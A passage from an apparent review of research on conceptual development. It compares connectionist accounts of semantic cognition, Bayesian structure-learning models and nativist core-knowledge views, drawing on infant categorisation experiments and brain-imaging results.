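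Ahn came close to this in a 1998 experiment on an invented orchid, the Coryanthes. Every participant learned that 80% of these orchids contain a substance called Eucalyptol and that 80% attract male bees. Half learned that the Eucalyptol attracts the bees, and half that the bees bring the Eucalyptol from other flowers. Participants thought a flower with only one of the two properties was more likely to be a Coryanthes if it had the one they had learned was the cause. The stated frequencies were identical, so they can't explain the difference.

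Rogers and McClelland reply that people already know a lot about flowers, including that members of a species tend to make the same chemicals. To separate this knowledge from the effect of causal order, they propose a different story in which the orchids grow beside a smelter. Either workers pick the flowers and drop ash into the petals, or ash kills the flowers and the workers have to remove them. The causal order reverses exactly as in Ahn's experiment, but neither property is the kind that usually identifies a flower. They predict that people will give the two properties equal weight. If people still favoured the cause, that would be strong evidence that causes have a special status.

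Invented animals would allow a more thorough test, because the experimenter would control everything the learner knew about them. A large set of properties could occur together for no apparent reason, while two other properties had an obvious causal link to each other but no connection with the set. If concepts depend on coherent covariation, people should learn the large set first and sort the animals by it. If concepts depend on causal beliefs, the linked pair should matter more than its correlations would suggest.

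The blicket box could provide a similar test with young children. Rogers and McClelland attribute the result with the finger to what children have learned about machines, which usually respond to touch. An experimenter could first let children play with several boxes that respond to a block waved above them but never to touch. On the learning account, these children should name blocks by their effect in the condition where Gopnik and Sobel's children named them by colour and shape.

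## The case that some structure must be built in

A child who learns from a few boxes how machines respond must already see the box, the block and the hand as separate things. Nativists think infants can do this because they begin life with some knowledge of objects. Another group of critics builds Bayesian models, which use probability to choose among explicit structures such as trees and chains. These critics argue that people need such structures to learn so much from so little evidence, but they make no particular claim about newborns. Someone could accept either position and reject the other.

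### What infants may know from the start

According to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, infants start with "core knowledge," which consists of a few separate systems, including ones for objects, agents and number. The object system represents objects as holding together as they move, following continuous paths without passing through other things, and affecting each other only on contact.

The evidence comes mostly from how long infants look, since they tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In 1992 Spelke and her colleagues dropped a ball behind a screen in front of four-month-olds, then raised the screen to show the ball on the floor. They then added a shelf above the floor and dropped the ball again. The infants looked longer when the ball turned up on the floor, where they had seen it before, than when it was on the shelf, apparently because it would have had to pass through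 the shelf. In the same year Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen and put a second doll behind the screen as they watched. The infants looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one doll instead of two.

Nativists also argue that a learner that only counts which properties occur together needs some other way to determine where one thing ends and another begins. To notice that wings go with feathers, it has to assign both to the same thing, but the eye receives only a changing, unlabeled pattern of light. Carey, who uses the term "core cognition" for what learners start with, adds that no combination of sensory features amounts to the idea of an agent or an object. She doesn't think core cognition includes the ideas of bird and fish.

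Core knowledge of agents could therefore explain why infants distinguish animals from other things before they have learned much about either, but it wouldn't explain why the distinction between birds and fish emerges before the one between robins and canaries.

Rogers and McClelland reply that four months is long enough to learn a good deal. Their network quickly learns whatever is true of every item, and this might be how infants learn that objects persist and that unsupported objects fall. Some of what infants know about falling does seem to build up gradually. Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues found that three-month-olds expect a box to fall if it isn't touching a platform, but that infants don't consider how much of the box is resting on the platform until they are about six and a half months old.

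The results from newborns are mixed. After watching a rod move behind a block that hides its middle, four-month-olds look longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had taken the rod to be whole. In 1990 Alan Slater and his colleagues found the opposite preference in newborns, which suggests that infants have to learn to fill in the hidden part. But newborns see smooth motion poorly, and in a later experiment that used flickering motion they responded like four-month-olds.

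The reply about fast learning also assumes what Spelke says needs explaining. Rumelhart's network can quickly learn what is true of every item because each item is presented as its own unit, so the network never has to find the items in a scene.

### How a Bayesian model finds a tree

Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum published the best-known structured model in 2008. It takes a table of items and their properties and looks for the structure that best explains the data. The structure can take one of eight forms, including separate clusters, a chain, a ring, a tree and a grid. The model found a tree for animal species, a chain for the votes of Supreme Court justices, and separate clusters for friendships among prisoners.

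For each form, the model begins with all the items in one group and splits groups by a rule specific to that form. The rule for a chain turns one group into two neighbours, while the rule for a tree turns it into two branches. The model keeps the splits that most improve a score, then compares the best structures of all the forms. For a structure S of form F and a table of data D, the score is

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

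The first term is the probability that the structure would produce the observed table. The middle term gives higher probability to structures with fewer points. The last term gives all forms equal probability.

The earlier table of the canary, salmon, oak and rose illustrates this with a simpler rule than Kemp and Tenenbaum's. Suppose each property starts as present or absent with equal probability and has a one-in-ten chance of flipping each time it crosses a link. The two candidate structures are a tree that groups the two animals together and the two plants together, and a chain that runs from canary to salmon to oak to rose.

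| Property | Probability under the tree | Probability under the chain |
|---|---|---|
| can grow | 0.271 | 0.365 |
| can move | 0.066 | 0.041 |
| has roots | 0.066 | 0.041 |
| can fly | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| can swim | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| has bark | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| has petals | 0.037 | 0.041 |

Multiplying down the columns shows that the whole table is about 109 times more probable under the tree than under the chain. Most of the difference comes from swimming and bark. The salmon is in the middle of the chain, so a property that only the salmon has must change on one side of it and change back on the other.

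The tree also has three branching points that the chain lacks. If each extra point makes a structure 20 times less likely in advance, the tree starts at a disadvantage of 8,000 to 1, which the 109 to 1 evidence from seven properties can't overcome. Fourteen properties in the same proportions would favor the tree by 109 × 109, or about 11,900 to 1, and the model would switch from the chain to the tree.

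Kemp and Tenenbaum's model made a similar switch with real animals. Given five properties per species, it grouped the species into separate clusters. With twenty, it arranged them in a tree, and with more properties the tree gained finer branches, such as one for dogs and wolves. This model also moves from coarse to fine, but because it receives more facts, whereas Rumelhart's network separates its categories while going through the same facts repeatedly.

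Repeating facts that a learner already knows should therefore leave the Bayesian model's structure unchanged, but should keep moving a network's representations apart. The Bayesian model also predicts that a learner can switch abruptly from one form to another, and that someone who already knows the form of a domain can fit new items into it from very few facts.

The Bayesian account also predicts that what a learner infers from examples will depend on how they were chosen. Fei Xu and Tenenbaum taught preschoolers new words, and found that children who had heard a word used for three Dalmatians extended it less widely than children who had heard it used for only one. On the Bayesian account, this is because three Dalmatians would be a strange coincidence if the word meant "dog". If one dog in ten were a Dalmatian, three dogs picked at random would all be Dalmatians only one time in a thousand.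 In a similar experiment with invented objects, either the teacher chose all the examples or the children chose some of them. The children extended the word more widely when they had helped to choose, since the narrow range of examples was then weaker evidence of what the word meant. A network that received only pairs of objects and words would learn the same thing in both conditions, but one that also received information about who was choosing might not.

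Quinlan (2008), in *Time for a re-think*, thinks the problems with networks are serious enough to justify turning to rational models of this kind. Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Structured models of semantic cognition* (2008), suggest instead that the two approaches may be compatible because they describe the mind at different levels. A Bayesian model specifies which conclusion the evidence supports, and a network might be the machinery that reaches it. Saxe and colleagues object that nobody has described neural machinery that could reach these conclusions from a stream of examples.

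They also object that the Bayesian learner needs its list of forms in advance. Tenenbaum later conceded much of this in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (2018), written with Brenden Lake and Neil Lawrence. The earlier model, they acknowledged, considers only particular forms and is given each of them as initial knowledge. Their newer model can connect items in any way but favors few connections, so a tree or a ring can emerge without being on a list. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because the newer model builds in only a bias toward sparse structures, and a network that starts with small weights also has a built-in bias.

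### What the researchers give the network

Rumelhart's network contains no list of forms, but its critics say that the researchers still supply much of the answer by choosing the properties, giving each item its own input unit, providing the correct facts, and taking those facts from a domain that is already hierarchical.

The choice of properties gives the network information that an infant would have to discover. To enter "has wings" for both the robin and the canary, someone has to decide that their wings are the same property and that a salmon's fins are a different one, whereas an infant sees only a variety of shapes. The item units raise a similar problem, because they identify the canary as a canary every time it appears.

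How damaging this is depends on which part of the network corresponds to a concept. Snedeker (2008), in *Reading Semantic Cognition as a theory of concepts*, distinguishes two readings. If the concepts are the input and output units, the network has all its concepts from the start and only learns facts that connect them. If they are the patterns in the hidden layer, the concepts themselves change during training. Rogers and McClelland need the second reading, because they say the hidden patterns are what differentiate.

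When Rogers and McClelland simulated experiments with infants, they replaced the item units with distributed inputs. Each object is a pattern over many units, and objects that look alike have similar patterns. The network then has to learn which inputs belong together, but the researchers still choose which visible features the patterns represent.

In *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition* (2020), Jain, Lake and Gureckis trained a network directly on image pixels and reproduced several of the original model's results. Nobody had to describe the images to the network in terms of wings or fins, which answers the objection that the order in which categories separate depends on hand-coded inputs. But someone still had to choose images of particular categories, and a network given a picture of one object doesn't have to pick that object out of a scene or follow it as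 it moves.

Training on pixels also makes the result harder to interpret, because robins look like canaries and so some of the grouping is already in the input. Saxe and colleagues show, for a special case of their linear network, that similarities among inputs speed up learning when they match the distinctions the network has to make and slow it down when they don't. A network trained on images might therefore separate plants from animals early because they look different, regardless of the facts it learns about them. Training it on the same images with the facts reassigned would show how much appearance and facts each contribute.

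Rogers and McClelland answer the charge about the teacher by treating the network's output as a prediction and the target as what happens next. A child who sees a bird on a branch expects it to fly off, and learns from whether it does. But in every lesson the network receives the targets for all 36 properties at once. A child watching a canary asleep in its cage doesn't see it fly or sing, and has to avoid concluding that it can't. Rogers and McClelland assume that occasional, incomplete observations would eventually have the same effect as receiving all the targets at once.

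### Training data that are not a tree

Saxe and colleagues gave the most mathematical reply to the objection that the training set is already hierarchical. They trained their linear network on data generated from several kinds of structure, including clusters, rings, grids and orderings. Items close together in each structure tended to share properties. The same network learned all of these structures without being given a list of candidate forms.

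A ring of six colours (red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple) shows what happens when there are no branches. Suppose neighbouring colours have a similarity of 0.5, colours two steps apart 0.2, and opposite colours 0.1. Each mode is now a wave around the ring. The same kind of sum as before gives the multipliers, whose square roots determine the speed of learning.

| Mode | Multiplier | Relative strength |
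|---|---|---|
| the same for all colours | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| one rise and fall around the ring (two modes) | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| two rises and falls (two modes) | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| alternating from each colour to the next | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The two modes with one rise and fall are equally strong, so they grow together. They place the colours along two perpendicular directions, which spreads the six colours into a circle. At this stage the network distinguishes all six colours, without first dividing them into two groups. The modes with two rises and falls take about 1.7 times as long to learn. The network still learns gradual variation before rapid variation, but it doesn't learn broad categories before narrow ones, because the data contain no such categories.

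Some properties don't follow the branches of a category tree. A hen resembles a rooster in most ways, but it is female, like a cow. If six properties separate hens and roosters from cows and bulls, and two separate the females from the males, the difference in kind is about 1.7 times as strong as the difference in sex. The network separates the birds from the cattle first. It then separates male from female in both kinds at once, along a single direction. A tree would have to include this distinction twice, once under each kind.

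Saxe and colleagues conclude that structural forms "need not be built in". Their results support this when the weights start near zero, the inputs are uncorrelated, and there are very many properties, each generated from the structure independently of the others. For cross-cutting data, they designed the pattern of similarities by hand. So the network can learn a form that isn't built in, but only if the data express it clearly.

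Even when a network's representations are arranged in a ring that a researcher can see on a map, the network has no separate representation of "ring" that it could reuse for another set of items. Kemp and Tenenbaum's model explicitly includes the form in its answer. A learner who knows that monkeys in a troop have a strict order of dominance can conclude that A dominates C after seeing only that A dominates B and B dominates C. The linear network would have to learn about each new troop from the beginning.

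### Two canaries with the same properties

One of Gary Marcus's objections in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) is that these networks can't distinguish individuals from kinds. They represent a particular canary the same way they represent canaries in general, as a pattern of activity that reflects a set of properties.

Suppose a child has two canaries, Pip and Dot, that look and behave alike, and Pip hurts a wing. If the network has one canary unit, it cannot record which bird is hurt. If it has a unit for each bird, it will learn almost the same representation for both, just as it did for the five cats with identical properties. If we then teach it that Pip has a hurt wing by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property, it will learn the same about Dot. The network can correct this with further training, but only by treating Pip and Dot as two very narrow kinds of canary.

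Counting is also a problem, because an input unit for "canary" is on whether one canary is present or two. The infants in Wynn's experiment apparently expected two dolls that looked alike, so they must have been tracking something other than the dolls' properties. People also distinguish between changing an individual and replacing it. If someone dyes Pip green, Pip is still the injured bird, but a third canary bought because it looks just like Pip did is not.

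The division between slow and fast memory systems is a partial reply. The fast system, which Rumelhart's network lacks, could store the fact that Pip hurt a wing on Tuesday without changing what the child knows about canaries. But it would still need information to tell two identical birds apart, and that would have to come from following each bird through space and time. Spelke attributes this ability to core knowledge of objects. Saxe and colleagues leave open a related problem for their theory, which is how to bind items to their roles in events.

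### What evidence would separate learned from built-in structure

Looking times at four or five months can't settle the question, because infants of that age have already seen thousands of objects move, disappear and return. Experimenters can't control what a human infant sees from birth, but they can control what a chick sees, and chicks walk and search for things within days of hatching. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks that had never seen one object hide another. When an object they had become attached to disappeared, the chicks tended to search behind a screen large enough to hide it rather than one that was too small. This is hard to explain by learning from similar events, but it shows only that a bird's brain can start with expectations about hidden objects, not that a human brain does.

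The most useful experiments with people would vary factors that the accounts treat differently. One group of children could hear a few facts about invented animals many times, and another many facts a few times each. If repetition alone makes the children's categories finer, that favours a network, and if only new facts do, that favours a Bayesian learner. Experimenters could also teach children the order of dominance in one invented troop, then give them two or three facts about a new troop. Children who immediately fill in the rest of the order must have carried over something more general than the properties of the first troop. That would count against a network that has to learn each troop separately. It wouldn't show that the general form was innate, because the children might have learned it from earlier examples.

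To test whether an inborn system for agents determines the first division, an experimenter could invent objects with a large set of properties that vary together but don't depend on whether the object moves by itself. A learner guided only by coherent covariation should sort the objects by those properties. If young infants still separated the self-moving objects first, however the other properties were arranged, covariation within the experiment couldn't be the reason. Younger infants would provide a stronger test because they would have had less time to learn outside the laboratory that self-motion matters.

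## Evidence that infants separate broad categories first

Infants can't list the attributes of a chair or judge whether a canary has skin, so psychologists infer their categories from what they look at and pick up. Several such studies suggest that infants distinguish animals from vehicles or furniture before they distinguish one kind of animal from another. The researchers used three main methods, and some of their disagreements come from differences in method.

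### Looking, touching and examining

Looking-time experiments work with infants as young as two months. Alessandroni and Rodríguez (2020), in *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood*, describe the usual procedure. An experimenter familiarises the infant with a series of pictures from one category, such as cats, then shows a new cat next to a dog. The preference score is the time spent looking at the dog divided by the total time spent looking at both pictures. If infants look at the dog for six seconds and the cat for four, the score is 0.6. An average reliably above 0.5 suggests that the infants grouped the new cat with the earlier ones. Researchers often test other groups of infants to check that they can tell one cat from another and don't simply prefer dogs. But the infants may have formed the category during the experiment, so a high score doesn't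 show that they knew anything about cats beforehand.

Sequential touching suits one- and two-year-olds. The experimenter puts toys from two categories in front of a child and records the order in which the child touches them. With four animals and four vehicles, a child who moved at random from one toy to another would stay within the same category three times in seven. Runs longer than expected by chance suggest that the child sees two groups. The experimenter does not familiarise the child with either category first, so the child has to rely on categories they already have. However, a child who shows no long runs may know the difference and not care about it.

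Object examination is familiarisation with toys instead of pictures, and researchers generally use it with infants from about seven months old. Infants handle several toys from one category, one at a time, and then get a new toy from the same category and one from a different category. The psychologist Jean Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, counts only the time infants spend actively examining a toy, leaving out mouthing, banging and passive looking. She suspects that infants think about what a thing is while they examine it, though she is less sure of this than of the same claim about sequential touching.

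### Toy animals and toy vehicles

In 1991, Mandler, Patricia Bauer and Laraine McDonough used sequential touching, following an earlier study by Mandler and Bauer. In 1993 and 1998, Mandler and McDonough used object examination with younger infants. The table combines the results that Mandler reports.

| Method and age | Distinctions the children made | Distinctions they didn't make |
|---|---|---|
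| Touching, 18 and 24 months | animals, vehicles, plants, furniture and utensils from one another; dogs from birds or fish; cars from airplanes | dogs from rabbits; cars from motorcycles; tables from chairs; spoons from forks |
| Examination (1993), 7 to 11 months | animals from vehicles; birds from airplanes (from 9 months); some kinds of vehicle | dogs from rabbits or fish |
| Examination (1998), 7 to 11 months | furniture from animals and vehicles (by 9 months); plants from animals and vehicles (at 11 months); dogs from birds; dogs from cats (at 11 months) | tables, chairs and beds |

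Infants mostly made the broad distinctions first, but vehicles were an exception. Infants under a year old already distinguished cars from airplanes and motorcycles. Mandler suggests the reason is that infants in southern California see a lot of traffic from their car seats. That would fit an account based on experience, but she notes that nobody has tested it. The vehicle results also depend on the method, since two-year-olds did not separate cars from motorcycles in the touching task.

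Mandler writes that infants of 7 to 11 months in the 1993 experiment did not distinguish dogs from fish, but Rogers and McClelland, in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, write that the 9-month-olds failed and the 11-month-olds succeeded. The 1998 comparison of dogs with cats is clearer evidence that finer distinctions come later. Infants did not distinguish the two at 7 months, began to at 9 months and succeeded at 11 months.

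The amount of familiarisation can also change the result. Sandra Waxman and Dana Markow gave 12-month-olds half as many familiarisation trials as Mandler and McDonough had, and the infants distinguished cows from dinosaurs but not animals from vehicles. Mandler's explanation is that infants can notice in a few trials that cows look alike, but need more trials to notice what a varied set of animals has in common. If so, infants who already have a broad category may still need time to recognise that it applies to the toys in front of them.

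In a 2002 study, Sabina Pauen also reported a shift from global to basic-level categories. She followed the same infants as they grew older, whereas most infant studies compare different children at each age.

### Mammals and furniture at two months

Paul Quinn and Mark Johnson found a similar order at a much younger age. They familiarised two-month-olds with pictures of cats, then paired a new cat with a rabbit, an elephant or a dog. The infants showed no reliable preference for the other animal. Another group, who saw pictures of various mammals, did not treat a new mammal as novel but looked longer at a piece of furniture.

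Mandler doubts that we can learn much about concepts from this. Mammals have faces and furniture doesn't, so infants could separate the pictures by faces alone. She also points out that the animals were all mammals, and that including birds, fish and worms would have made the category much more varied. In an unpublished study, her laboratory tested 11-month-olds with pictures of this wider range of animals and found that the infants did not separate them from vehicles when the shapes were similar.

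In *A Global-to-Basic Trend in Early Categorization*, Younger and Fearing (2000) familiarised infants between 4 and 10 months old with two basic-level categories at once and varied how distinct the two were. Infants could form either one broad category covering both or two narrower ones, and the researchers describe a trend with age from the broad category to the narrower ones.

### From 4 to 19 months

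In *Visual object categorization in infancy*, Spriet, Abassi and colleagues (2022) showed infants pairs of photographs without a familiarisation phase. They tested separate groups of 24 or 25 infants, aged 4, 10 and 19 months. The 72 photographs came from eight categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, big natural objects, small natural objects, big artificial objects and small artificial objects. Each infant saw up to 36 pairs, for five seconds per pair.

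For every pair of pictures, the researchers divided the difference in looking time between the two by the total looking time. If an infant looked at one picture for three seconds and the other for one second, the pair scored 0.5. The researchers assumed that infants look about equally long at things they see as similar, so pairs from different categories should score higher than pairs from the same category. The table shows how much higher the different-category pairs scored, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically reliable.

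| Distinction | 4 months | 10 months | 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| animate from inanimate | 0.022 | 0.061* | 0.095* |
| human from nonhuman | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.158* |
| all eight categories from one another | 0.048 | 0.057 | 0.135* |

At 4 months, infants shown two images looked longer at the one that was larger, more compact and less elongated. At 10 months these properties no longer predicted where infants looked, and they reliably distinguished only animate from inanimate things. By 19 months they also distinguished humans from other animals. When each category was tested separately, they picked out human bodies, animal bodies, animal faces and small natural objects. They still didn't divide inanimate things into natural and artificial or into big and small, so the finer distinctions appeared mostly among living things.

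Spriet and colleagues then tested another 24 four-month-olds with the objects resized to cover the same number of pixels. These infants did distinguish animate from inanimate things, with a difference of 0.076. The youngest infants apparently had the distinction already, but differences in image size had outweighed it. This puts the first split at 4 months or earlier. It is also consistent with the table, where the animate–inanimate scores at 4 and 10 months do not differ reliably.

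A preference for animals could produce some of these results. Ten-month-olds looked at animate things for an average of 2.04 seconds and at inanimate things for 1.60 seconds, so a zebra next to a hammer would give a high score even if the infant just found animals more interesting. Spriet and colleagues reply that their measure could detect a category without any shared preference for it, but in their data the two always occurred together.

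*What lies behind a baby's eyes* (2022), a statement from the French national research centre (CNRS), concludes that humans are born with a neural organisation predisposed to represent such categories, but the study included no infants younger than four months.

### Whether broad categories only look more different

Animals usually look more different from vehicles than dogs do from rabbits. If infants respond only to appearance, they will separate broad categories first, whether or not they know what the things are.

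Mandler and McDonough's 1993 experiment includes the most useful control. Their toy birds had outstretched wings and were shaped very much like the toy airplanes, yet infants as young as 9 months distinguished the two. At the same age, infants didn't distinguish dogs from fish, which differ much more in shape. Shutts and Spelke (2004), in *Straddling the Perception Concept Boundary*, list this kind of contrast among Mandler's main evidence that the early categories are conceptual. Three-month-olds can tell cats from dogs in pictures, so the infants could probably see the difference between the dogs and the fish but didn't treat it as important.

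Objects with similar shapes can still look different in other ways, such as in their eyes and texture. Pauen therefore made toy animals and toy furniture with similar legs and textures, and used the same parts for the animals' eyes and the furniture's knobs. Rogers and McClelland report that 11-month-olds separated these toys as readily as another group of infants separated realistic ones.

Taniguchi, Tanabe-Ishibashi and Itakura (2020), in *The Categorization of Objects With Uniform Texture at Superordinate and Living/Non-living Levels*, 3D-printed animals, vegetables and fruit, vehicles and tools in the same translucent resin to remove differences in colour and texture. Seven-month-olds spent more time examining the object from a new category, but 4- and 5-month-olds didn't. But the analysis covered only 32 infants spread over eight months of age, and the 8-, 9- and 11-month-olds showed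 no reliable preference either. The objects still differed in shape, so the experiment rules out texture as a necessary cue but not appearance in general.

Other results suggest that infants rely on particular visible parts. David Rakison and his colleagues gave 12-month-olds trucks with animal legs and cows with wheels. The infants grouped the legged trucks with animals and the wheeled cows with vehicles. Rogers and McClelland think these results are compatible with Pauen's, because in Rakison's toys two very informative cues, legs and wheels, conflicted with all the other features, while in Pauen's toys no single part identified the category.

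A visible part may also matter because of what infants have learned about it. Anderson, Meagher and colleagues (2018), in *Animacy cues facilitate 10-month-olds' categorization of novel objects with similar insides*, showed infants unfamiliar objects that looked different on the outside but had the same insides. The infants grouped the objects when they had eyes, but not when they had no added parts or a plastic spoon on top. The spoons were also a shared visible part, so infants must have given eyes more weight than spoons.

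Together, the controls make it unlikely that overall visual difference explains why infants separate broad categories first. Infants may still use appearance, though, and few experiments compare a broad and a fine contrast while keeping the visual difference equal. Slow vision could also limit early categories, for reasons unrelated to concepts or to how properties covary. Hochmann, Spriet and Papeo (2026), in *Slow vision as a developmental feature*, suggest that an immature brain may be slow to combine visual information into complex representations.

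### "Moves by itself" as a meaning or a property

Mandler explains the order by distinguishing two processes. Through perceptual categorisation, infants automatically learn what things look like, and they can make very fine distinctions. Conceptual categorisation depends on attending to what things do. A dog and a bird move differently, but an infant who analyses both movements can notice that both animals start moving by themselves. Mandler calls simple meanings like this image-schemas. Other examples are that something responds to events at a distance, or that one thing contains another. Infants combine several image-schemas into a first concept of an animal, then learn that things that move by themselves tend to have faces and limbs. After that, they can recognise even a motionless toy as an animal.

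On this view, the first concepts are broad because the first meanings are vague. "Moves by itself" is true of dogs, fish and birds, so it can't distinguish them.

There is evidence that infants connect movement with kinds of thing. In *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants*, infants saw an animal and a vehicle, then a moving shadow, and looked longer when the next object didn't match the shadow's movement. Poulin-Dubois, Crivello and Wright (2015), in *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy*, showed 12-month-olds dots that either moved like a living body or didn't. Infants who had seen realistic biological motion grouped animals better in a later touching task. Both results fit Mandler's account, but infants who had only learned which movements go with which shapes might behave the same way. Self-motion also can't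 explain why 9-month-olds distinguish furniture from vehicles, so Mandler needs other meanings, based on the roles objects play in events.

Rogers and McClelland agree that infants group things by properties they can't see at the time, but attribute the importance of those properties to coherent covariation. In Simulation 4.1, they trained the version of the network with 21 plants and animals, without names. Its inputs were visible features such as "red", "big", "wings" and "petals", and it had to produce each item's other properties too, such as "can move" or "has roots".

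The researchers chose the visible features so that birds resembled other birds and trees resembled other trees, but no feature was shared by all the animals or all the plants. The network still separated plants from animals first. It could only have learned this division from the properties it had to predict. In the average of five runs, the network had formed the broad groups by epoch 1,000, and it formed the narrower ones later.

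They then imitated object examination. After "familiarising" the network with four similar birds, they tested it with a fifth bird that reliably shared only wings with them, and with plants and a fish that looked more like them. Five of the fish's six visible features also belonged to at least half of the four birds. Rogers and McClelland measured how far each test item's representation was from the average of the four birds' representations, and assumed that an infant would prefer whatever was further away:

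P(different category) = σ[s(d<sub>b</sub> − d<sub>w</sub>)]

Here d<sub>b</sub> is the distance to the item from a different category, d<sub>w</sub> is the distance to the odd bird, σ is the logistic function, and s sets how strongly the difference affects the choice. If d<sub>b</sub> were 2 and both d<sub>w</sub> and s were 1, the probability would be 0.73.

Early in training, the network's preference was near chance. It then began to prefer items from the other domain, such as a flower after the birds, and only later preferred the fish. By that point wings counted for more than the many features the fish shared with the birds, because wings had occurred with many other properties in training. Rogers and McClelland call this acquired salience. It could also explain why infants in Rakison's experiments relied on legs and wheels, and why eyes mattered more than spoons.

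Quinn and Johnson had already obtained a global-to-basic order in their own networks, described in *The Emergence of Perceptual Category Representations During Early Development*. Most of the inputs in their later simulations of mammals and furniture coded facial features, which were present for the animals and zero for the furniture, so a network could find the broad division in the input alone. Simulation 4.1 is a stronger answer to Mandler because its designers had removed that division from the network's perceptual input.

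Rogers and McClelland still built similarity into what the network had to predict. They decided in advance that a flounder's swimming and a gazelle's running were the same property, as they had with the wings of the robin and the canary. Mandler wants to explain how infants recognise this similarity, and Rogers and McClelland acknowledge that their model assumes it. They reply that the network still has to discover how much movement matters. A flying robin shares movement with a walking goat and redness with a rose, and no single event shows which similarity is more important. The network can learn that movement matters more only from coherent covariation across many events.

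So the accounts are partly compatible. Infants may need something like Mandler's analysis to detect self-motion, and covariation may then make self-motion important. Rogers and McClelland acknowledge that they also have to assume that the properties separating animals from other things form the strongest pattern in what infants experience. The simulation doesn't test this assumption.

Mandler (2008), in *Some suggested additions to the semantic cognition model*, calls their account powerful but thinks it needs to include infants' attentional biases and the difference between fast and slow learning. She also objects that it can't explain why people become aware of some covarying information but not the rest. In an example from her earlier article, infants can tell male faces from female ones by about six months, yet even adults can't say what information they use to do it.

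Her point about fast learning applies to the simulated experiment. Rogers and McClelland kept the weights fixed while they presented the four birds, so the network learned nothing from them. Results from the 12-month-olds who had only half the usual familiarisation suggest that infants do learn something useful during the session.

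## Evidence that children begin with basic-level categories

Children usually call a poodle "dog" before they call it "animal" or "poodle". If the words children learn first match the categories they form first, children start in the middle of the hierarchy and learn the broader and finer categories later. Rosch and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in 1976, and many psychologists came to accept it.

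### Why the middle level might come first

The attribute lists that Rosch and colleagues collected suggested that members of a basic category resemble one another and differ from members of neighbouring categories. A child who knew nothing about how adults classify animals would therefore find the clearest divisions between kinds such as dog, bird and fish.

Their other experiments fitted this account. Children grouped things of the same basic kind, such as two chairs, at a younger age than they grouped different kinds of furniture, and they learned basic names first. Adults naming pictures mostly used the basic name even when they knew the others. They were also quicker to confirm that something was a chair than that it was furniture. O'Connor, Cree and McRae (2009), in *Conceptual Hierarchies in a Flat Attractor Network*, add that people generally name objects fastest at the basic level.

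The basic-level advantage depends on the object and the person. Rogers and McClelland note that adults prefer to call a penguin "penguin" rather than "bird", and that experts lose some of the advantage in their own field.

Mervis and Crisafi (1982), in *Order of Acquisition of Subordinate-, Basic-, and Superordinate-Level Categories*, tested whether children from the age of two learn basic categories first, then superordinate ones, then subordinate ones. Psychologists often cite their work as evidence that basic categories come first. In this sequence, children still learn the category of animals before they separate poodles from other dogs, so it conflicts with progressive differentiation only in placing basic categories before superordinate ones.

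These children were also much older than the infants who seem to separate animals from vehicles, so they may have had both levels for a long time. Sorting two cats together tests the basic level only if the item left out is a different kind of animal, because a child who leaves out a car may be separating animals from vehicles.

The evidence from adults' naming speed is open to a similar doubt. In *The Development of Global-Level Categorization*, Peykarjou, Hoehl and Pauen (2024) cite experiments in which adults under difficult viewing conditions could tell whether something was living sooner than they could tell what kind of thing it was. The basic level's advantage in naming may therefore have more to do with finding words than with recognising things.

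### Cats and dogs at three months

Better evidence for the basic level would come from infants too young to talk. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr, 2023) describes an experiment by Quinn, Eimas and Tarr in which infants of three and four months could tell cats from dogs by their silhouettes alone. A silhouette shows no fur, eyes or colour, so overall shape must have been enough.

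Infants see poorly at this age, and Jinsi and colleagues think this may help them, because blur removes details that vary within a category but preserves overall shape. They trained an image network on pictures that began blurred and gradually became sharp, and it learned basic categories better than one trained only on sharp pictures. The benefit appeared only with grey pictures. But at that stage they trained the network on basic categories alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether blur helps more with these than with broader ones. Jinsi and colleagues also point out that the infants saw only 18 cats and 18 dogs, on white backgrounds, and may have relied on features that wouldn't separate other kinds of animal.

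In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024) write that, in looking-time studies, infants distinguish animals such as cats and dogs between 4 and 10 months, and animate from inanimate things between 10 and 19 months. This order is the reverse of progressive differentiation. However, the 10-to-19-month range comes from Spriet and colleagues, whose four-month-olds distinguished animate from inanimate things when the pictures were the same size. The methods also differ, since experiments with cats and dogs typically familiarise infants with one of the two first, whereas Spriet and colleagues used no familiarisation.

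### Scanning awake infants

Brain scans can measure both levels at once, without the infant having to choose where to look. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The researchers scanned 130 infants at about two months and 65 at about nine months, along with 17 adults. After removing scans with too much head movement, they had usable data from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds.

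The infants lay awake in the scanner, listening to nursery rhymes, while pictures grew larger in front of them. The pictures showed three examples from each of 12 categories. Four categories were animals (cat, bird, crab and squirrel), four were small objects (rubber duck, dishes, food and towel) and four were large objects (tree, fence, shopping cart and supermarket shelves).

O'Doherty and colleagues focused on the ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. They recorded the pattern of activity across this region for each picture, then correlated the patterns for every pair of pictures, always taking the two patterns from different infants or different scans. If pictures of two cats produce more similar patterns than pictures of a cat and a towel, the region carries some information about the category.

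To measure how much, the researchers compared the whole table of similarities with the table they would expect if the region divided the pictures perfectly into, say, animate and inanimate things. A correlation of 0 between the two tables would mean the division explained nothing. For the broad distinctions and for basic categories, they also controlled for the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness.

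| Distinction in the ventral visual cortex | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| animate from inanimate | 0.198 | 0.552 | 0.657 |
| large from small inanimate things | 0.089 | 0.299 | 0.263 |
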